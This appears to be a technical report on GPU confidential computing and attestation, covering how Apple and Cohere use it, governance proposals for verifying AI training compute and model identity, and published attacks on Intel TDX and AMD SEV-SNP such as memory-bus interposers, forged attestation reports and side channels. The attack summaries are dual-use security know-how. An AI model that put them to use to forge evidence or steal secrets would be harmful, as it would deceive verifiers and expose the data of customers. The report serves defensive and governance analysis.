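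At eight GPUs per attestation request, a rack of 72 would need nine requests and a cluster of 6,000 would need 750. A verifier could easily automate these requests. It would be harder to establish that all these GPUs, and no others, were working on the same job.

### Who runs the verifier

A customer can check the GPU's report with a local program or send it to NVIDIA's online service, but the local program depends on NVIDIA for the reference values and the status of the certificates. Intel Trust Authority issues no token if it uses the online service and cannot reach it, so an NVIDIA outage can prevent a protected service from obtaining its keys.

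Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements that the AI company uses in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs models for business customers. On AMD servers, a program on the customer's side sends the challenge and checks the CPU's evidence itself, but relies on NVIDIA to check the GPU's. On Intel servers, Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. In both cases, the evidence covers a public key created inside the CVM, which the customer's program uses to encrypt requests.

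Who signs the attestation result affects what an auditor can check later. On AMD servers, the customer's program signs the result with a temporary key, and Cohere concedes that a third party therefore cannot verify it afterwards. On Intel servers, Intel signs the token, and an outsider can check that signature. A regulator would need a token like Intel's or would have to run the verifier itself.

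### Making the measured software inspectable

A matching hash means little to a customer who doesn't know what the program does. Apple and Cohere both try to solve this by letting outsiders examine the software.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a user's Apple device. It originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish all the binaries (compiled programs) and give researchers tools and access to live test servers. Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved.

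Apple counts the host's software as part of the TCB and subjects it to the same inspection, rather than relying on the CVM alone to keep out a hostile host. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of this software so that it could be inspected. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to impersonate a server.

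Publication gives researchers a chance to find a program that records prompts, but it doesn't stop Apple from approving one. Apple's arrangement was incomplete at launch, and Apple said it would add the full set of protections gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the updated security guide was due later in the year.

Cohere goes further in one respect by promising source code. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported when the encrypted service launched in September 2026 that the company planned to publish its full serving stack, so that auditors could confirm that the stack does not log or leak data. Cohere's documentation describes the code as already open source and reproducibly built. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program with the same hash, so a customer can match the hash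 in the attestation report to published code.

Because the two accounts differ on whether publication has happened, a cautious customer would rebuild the software and compare the hashes before relying on it. Even then, some low-level firmware remains closed, as Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges. Cohere's *Supported models* specifies a single H100 for every model in the encrypted service, so the service is not evidence that this approach works across many GPUs.

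Academic researchers have built a similar system without the backing of a large company. *OpenPcc* (2026) combines CPU and GPU attestation with tamper-proof software logs on commercially available hardware. Its open-source prototype served an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Intel TDX and an H100.

### What governance proposals ask of attestation

Some researchers want to use trusted execution to check how companies and countries develop AI. They propose using it to protect model weights, prove which model someone tested or used, and report how much computation went into training.

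Protecting weights is the use closest to commercial practice. In NVIDIA's reference architecture for running models on customers' sites, the model company already sets the conditions for releasing the key that decrypts the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar controls for international security. Under this proposal, a country could run a powerful foreign model privately on approved chips but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

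The launch measurement identifies the serving program but usually not the weights, which are loaded later as data. To prove which model served a request, the program therefore has to hash the weights and include that hash in a signed report, along with the request and the answer. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, notes that a TDX report can include data supplied while the CVM is running. A regulator could then check that the model in use has the same hash as the one it tested.

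Testing can also take place inside a TEE, so that the developer does not reveal the model and the evaluator does not reveal the questions. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The paper describes confidential computing as helpful, but not required, for verification on AI chips.

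Reporting training compute is much harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes meters in the chip that track its activity, ideally inside a TEE. The chip would sign the readings with its own key, and a regulator could add them up to learn the size of a training run without seeing the data or the model. O'Gara and colleagues see such mechanisms as options that governments might use later. They leave open how to make TEEs work for verification across many GPUs and servers, and how to verify a dataset when only some of the GPUs handle it directly.

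Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Many of these processors could combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model used less than a stated amount of computation. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys and might also disable the AI chip.

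The guarantee processor could merely verify claims, or it could block computations that break agreed rules. The chip's owner or a group of states would set those rules, depending on the agreement. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it. As a first step, they recommend developing ways to verify training compute with the attestation features that GPUs already have.

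They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security could take several years. They also acknowledge that a chip cannot always distinguish harmful work from harmless. A program that searches for security flaws performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

### The multi-GPU claim of April 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 governance mechanisms. It concludes that TEEs need more research before they can verify AI work for regulators, mainly because GPU confidential computing does "not yet support multi-GPU workloads". This claim comes from an April 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, which added that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would support such workloads.

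The claim was already out of date when Ansari repeated it. NVIDIA supported eight Hopper GPUs in one CVM in August 2025, and Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s show that protected multi-GPU work can now also run with encrypted NVLink. Intel's service can attest eight such GPUs together. O'Gara and colleagues had predicted that confidential computing across several GPUs would probably require encryption hardware for NVLink, which NVIDIA then added.

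Ansari's broader conclusion in the same passage still holds. TEEs cannot attest full frontier training runs until confidential computing works across whole clusters, and eight GPUs are far from a cluster. But the recommendation to limit TEEs to single-GPU tasks is too cautious, because a regulator could now use them for an evaluation or a small training run on one eight-GPU server.

### When the owner of the chips is the suspect

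Commercial confidential computing protects a customer from the owner of the machine. In a treaty or a regulatory investigation, the owner may also be the developer who writes the training software. The verifier is an outsider who distrusts both the machine and the software. Larger protected clusters alone would not solve this problem.

The outsider would first need a trustworthy measure of the work done. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a privileged host can reset or falsify the activity counters on current GPUs, and that confidential mode does not guarantee an account of the resources used. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

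Monfared and colleagues suggest a stopgap that needs no trusted hardware. An outside computer sends the GPU a matrix multiplication based on a random number and times the answer, which arrives late if the GPU is busy with other work. The delay gives a rough indication of use but does not show what the other work is.

Even perfect meters would not prevent selective reporting. Suppose 6,000 GPUs each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 days:

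6,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This total exceeds the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If the owner reports only half the GPUs, the reported total falls to about 7.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, even though every signed reading is correct. The verifier therefore needs proof of which chips exchanged data during the run.

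O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving each chip a cryptographic identity and letting it communicate only with an approved group. They add that the owner could get around this by training copies of a model in several supposedly separate groups and using a few compromised devices to pass averaged gradients between them. Encrypted NVLink makes it more practical to restrict communication within a server, but not between servers, where the network cards are still unprotected. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, which would put the check at this weak point.

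The verifier must also approve the measured software, so developers would need a new inspection each time they changed their training code, which they do often. A small, fixed monitoring program that runs beneath the training code would avoid these repeated inspections, but only if the training code could not bypass it. No product offers such a monitor for large clusters.

The owner also has unlimited time alone with the hardware, and the threat models of current GPU TEEs exclude sophisticated physical attacks, so the GPUs would need seals, enclosures or regular inspections as well. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals and cameras in nuclear inspections. A rival state might also refuse to depend on NVIDIA, an American company that holds the root key, writes the closed firmware and supplies the reference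 values.

Finally, attestation cannot reveal chips that the owner never declares. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that an AI agreement would fail first at detecting these hidden chips as dangerous models come to require less computation. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 6,000 GPUs in the example above could fit in a smaller site, which inspectors would have to find through sales records, power use or informants.

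## Attacks and threats the protection does not cover

A GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, because the CVM running on the CPU checks the GPU's attestation report, holds the session keys and encrypts everything the GPU receives. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU's protection without having to break the GPU itself, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with cheap hardware.

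### Software flaws in the CPU's protection

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are designed to protect against a malicious host, so vendors usually fix flaws that a host can exploit through software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a processor setting that a hypervisor should not have been able to change. A hypervisor that changed it could corrupt a CVM running on the same core. AMD has released fixes.

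In 2026, a more serious attack called Fabricked let a host use altered boot firmware to read a CVM's memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD's threat model already treats this firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same without physical access and also lets the host change the CVM's memory.

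The attack in *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. It exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier family of flaws, and AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671. The Hacker News covered it alongside the Mior attack in November (*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

A customer renting an AMD server at the end of 2026 should ask which of these flaws the provider's firmware fixes. The customer can also require a minimum firmware version, which should exclude reports forged on a machine that lacks the fix, because AMD's attestation keys change with each security update.

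TDX has had software flaws too. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists two attacks from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler.

### Cheap attacks on the memory bus

The 2025 attacks WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail require physical access because the attacker must place a small device between the processor and its memory modules. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM worked on its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer servers with DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their device from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

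The underlying weakness is that TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract the key that authenticates a TDX machine's attestation reports. The machine was fully up to date, so requiring a minimum firmware version would not have prevented the attack. They also recovered a signing key from a program inside a CVM on AMD's newest processors.

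Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while server versions support up to 1 TB. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Memory encryption on these servers also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor cannot detect whether data is current. ShEF and GuardNN use counters or version numbers to detect old data, but TDX and SEV-SNP have no equivalent in their memory encryption. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploited this gap to interfere with CVMs on both platforms and forge attestation reports on TDX. The attacker needs control of the server and a device that can be installed in minutes. The device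 runs at full memory speed, whereas earlier DDR5 devices were easier to notice because they slowed the memory down.

Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for Battering RAM, according to *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

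AMD has sometimes fixed problems that are out of scope. In December 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a flaw that attackers need physical access to exploit. After BadRAM, an earlier memory attack, AMD added a start-up check, and attestation reports show whether the server has completed it, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). AMD has not fixed the weaknesses in the memory encryption itself.

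### Borrowed GPU reports

Only the CPU's report ties a GPU's report to a particular server. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore pair it with a real report from a GPU in another computer.

Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a tool for running containers in TDX, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a programming notebook and a language-model interface without any TEE protection. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025, and the company acknowledged it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. NVIDIA cannot fix the problem alone, because the stolen key belongs to the CPU.

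A client may also connect to the wrong machine even if nobody has stolen a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying the evidence and receiving the client's data. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

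Sakurai is less pessimistic about relaying. If the evidence includes the server's certificate, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the TEE, and Sakurai argues that stealing one requires a physical attack. This assumes the service has no bugs that leak its keys. If that assumption holds, the customer's main remaining question is who has physical access to the machine.

### Weak points between the CPU and the GPU

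An attacker who controls the host's software can read some of the metadata exchanged between a CVM and its GPU and change some of the control signals. The timing of a transfer may also reveal its size. Gu, Stephen and colleagues describe these weaknesses in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier version of the H100 analysis discussed above, and say they reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

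Gu and colleagues found that the host can infer a longer command's type "with high accuracy" from a plaintext header. The host can also see when the GPU records a memory fault, but this reveals little because faults are rare.

The only visible change NVIDIA has made is to memory wiping. Earlier drivers signed the wiping commands with a key they also used for other work, while later drivers have two separate keys for wiping. One of these was still unused when Gu and colleagues examined the driver, and they suggest NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the commands.

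NVIDIA has made no known public statement on the other findings. Gu and colleagues recommend closing the timing leak by making commands run in constant time. Direct access through TDISP should remove many of the weaknesses.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its timing or volume. On the CPU side, a malicious host can also observe which parts of memory a CVM uses. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that traces these accesses on Intel TDX to single 64-byte cache lines. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a toolkit for measuring similar leaks on SEV-SNP.

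Such traces could reveal information about a prompt even if the model runs on a GPU, because the CPU normally splits the prompt into tokens. It does this by looking up pieces of text in a table, and the pattern of look-ups depends on the prompt.

AMD considers both sets of techniques known and out of scope. It advises developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secret data, which is difficult for a complete serving framework. Its Zen 5 processors can hide a CVM's ciphertext and performance counters from the host, but someone with a device on the memory bus can still see the ciphertext. This limitation is serious for model owners because a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights through a ciphertext side channel, according to Unmitigated Risk.

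Traffic between GPUs can reveal the length of a prompt. Suppose a model represents each token with 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes and uses tensor parallelism. During prefill, each all-reduce then combines about

8,192 × 2 bytes × number of tokens

which is 16 MB for a 1,000-token prompt and 164 MB for a 10,000-token prompt. An observer who knows the model could estimate the length from the volume, although batching several prompts would blur the estimate. Reading this volume directly from NVLink requires physical access. NVIDIA has not documented any padding that would hide it.

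### Closed firmware and one manufacturer's keys

Anyone who can sign firmware, certificates and reference values with NVIDIA's keys could make altered firmware pass every check. That could be NVIDIA itself, someone who steals its keys, or a government that compels the company to cooperate. A valid signature also does not guarantee that the firmware is free of flaws, as Gu and colleagues point out.

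Attackers can get past signature checks without stealing a key. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash to validate microcode, the processor's internal software. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

Relying on one manufacturer can also cause false alarms. According to an NVIDIA advisory, some genuine Hopper GPUs failed attestation with early versions of driver 550 because NVIDIA had permanently switched off faulty memory channels in them, which changed the values that attestation measures. The company says this is not a security vulnerability, and there is no reason to doubt it. But without NVIDIA's explanation, a customer could not have distinguished this repair from tampering.

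NVIDIA had not opened the GPU's firmware to public inspection by the end of 2026. Apple requires two independent roots of trust, but this does not reveal what that firmware does.

### A curious administrator and a dishonest owner

A cloud company usually operates the hypervisor and also owns the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that, under the threat model, the company might attack through the hypervisor but is trusted not to attack the hardware physically. This makes sense for a customer who worries about a curious administrator. The administrator may control the host's software, but a physical attack would require bringing a device into a guarded data centre and opening a server without colleagues noticing.

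A state or company that owns the machines and wants to deceive an inspector faces none of these obstacles. It can choose the server, work on it in private for as long as it likes and order its own staff to help. The administrator wants to learn a secret, but the owner already knows the weights and data and wants to produce false evidence about them.

| Weakness | Access required | Vendor's reply | Use to a curious administrator | Use to a dishonest owner |
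|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws in SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software, sometimes its boot firmware | Fixes for some; check the rest | High until the provider installs fixes | High unless the inspector insists on fixed versions |
| Memory-bus attacks | Physical access and a cheap device | Out of scope | Low in a guarded data centre | Very high |
| Metadata between CPU and GPU | Control of the host's software | One visible change | Low, reveals activity but not content | Low |
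| Timing and volume of traffic | Control of the host, or a tap on NVLink | Out of scope for AMD's CPUs | Moderate, may reveal facts about prompts | Low |
| Manufacturer's signing keys | The manufacturer's help, or theft | Part of the design | Very low | High for a government that can compel the manufacturer |

Current hardware is probably good enough for cloud customers if the provider installs fixes promptly and controls access to its buildings. Customers can also ask for evidence that the server is in one of those buildings. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs the unique identifier of each of its CPUs, and the customer compares it with the identifier in the attestation report. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and works even if the attacker has stolen an attestation key from another machine, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the other machine's CPU. Intel offers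 a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

These endorsements are much less useful to an inspector because the suspect would be signing them. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. *PAL*M*, the proposal for attesting a model's properties, also excludes attacks on memory buses and physical swaps of GPUs from its threat model, though a dishonest owner could do either.

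The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what an inspector needs. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations keep a shared register of CPUs and their locations. Registration can require members to witness the machine in person and attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this costly compared with an organisation's own signature, but an inspector who suspects the owner needs an independent witness.

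GPU packages might need protection too, because a state has more resources than the attackers NVIDIA had in mind. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell encrypts its high-bandwidth memory, but an inspector should not rely on this unless NVIDIA clearly confirms it.

### What seals and inspections would add

A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a server since the last inspection. To reveal memory-bus attacks, the seal must cover the CPU and its memory modules as well as the GPU. Inspectors would also need to examine the machine before sealing it, in case the owner had already installed a device for such an attack.

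Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that would go further than a seal by erasing keys when it detects tampering. It would also contain all the AI chip's memory. Its guarantee processor would sign claims without relying on the host CPU's attestation key, so stealing that key would no longer be enough to forge them. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Inspectors would also have to monitor the supply chain, because an enclosure cannot reveal a change made before assembly.

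During site visits, inspectors can check the seals, compare the machines' identifiers with the attestation reports and trace the cables. A single announced visit would achieve little without seals, because the owner could remove a DDRop-style device beforehand and reinstall it afterwards.

Inspectors would not have to open every server. If the owner has tampered with a share *q* of them and the inspectors examine *m* at random, then

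chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

A site with 6,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 750 servers. If the owner has tampered with 75 of them, examining 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one tampered server, provided the tampering leaves visible evidence. Random checks therefore work well against an owner who hides a large share of a training run.

Inspections of a sample of servers work badly when one false report is enough. An owner who wants to pass off a different model during a safety evaluation may need to tamper with only one server, and examining 30 of the 750 servers would find that one only 4% of the time. For such an evaluation, the inspectors should choose and seal the server themselves, or bring their own.
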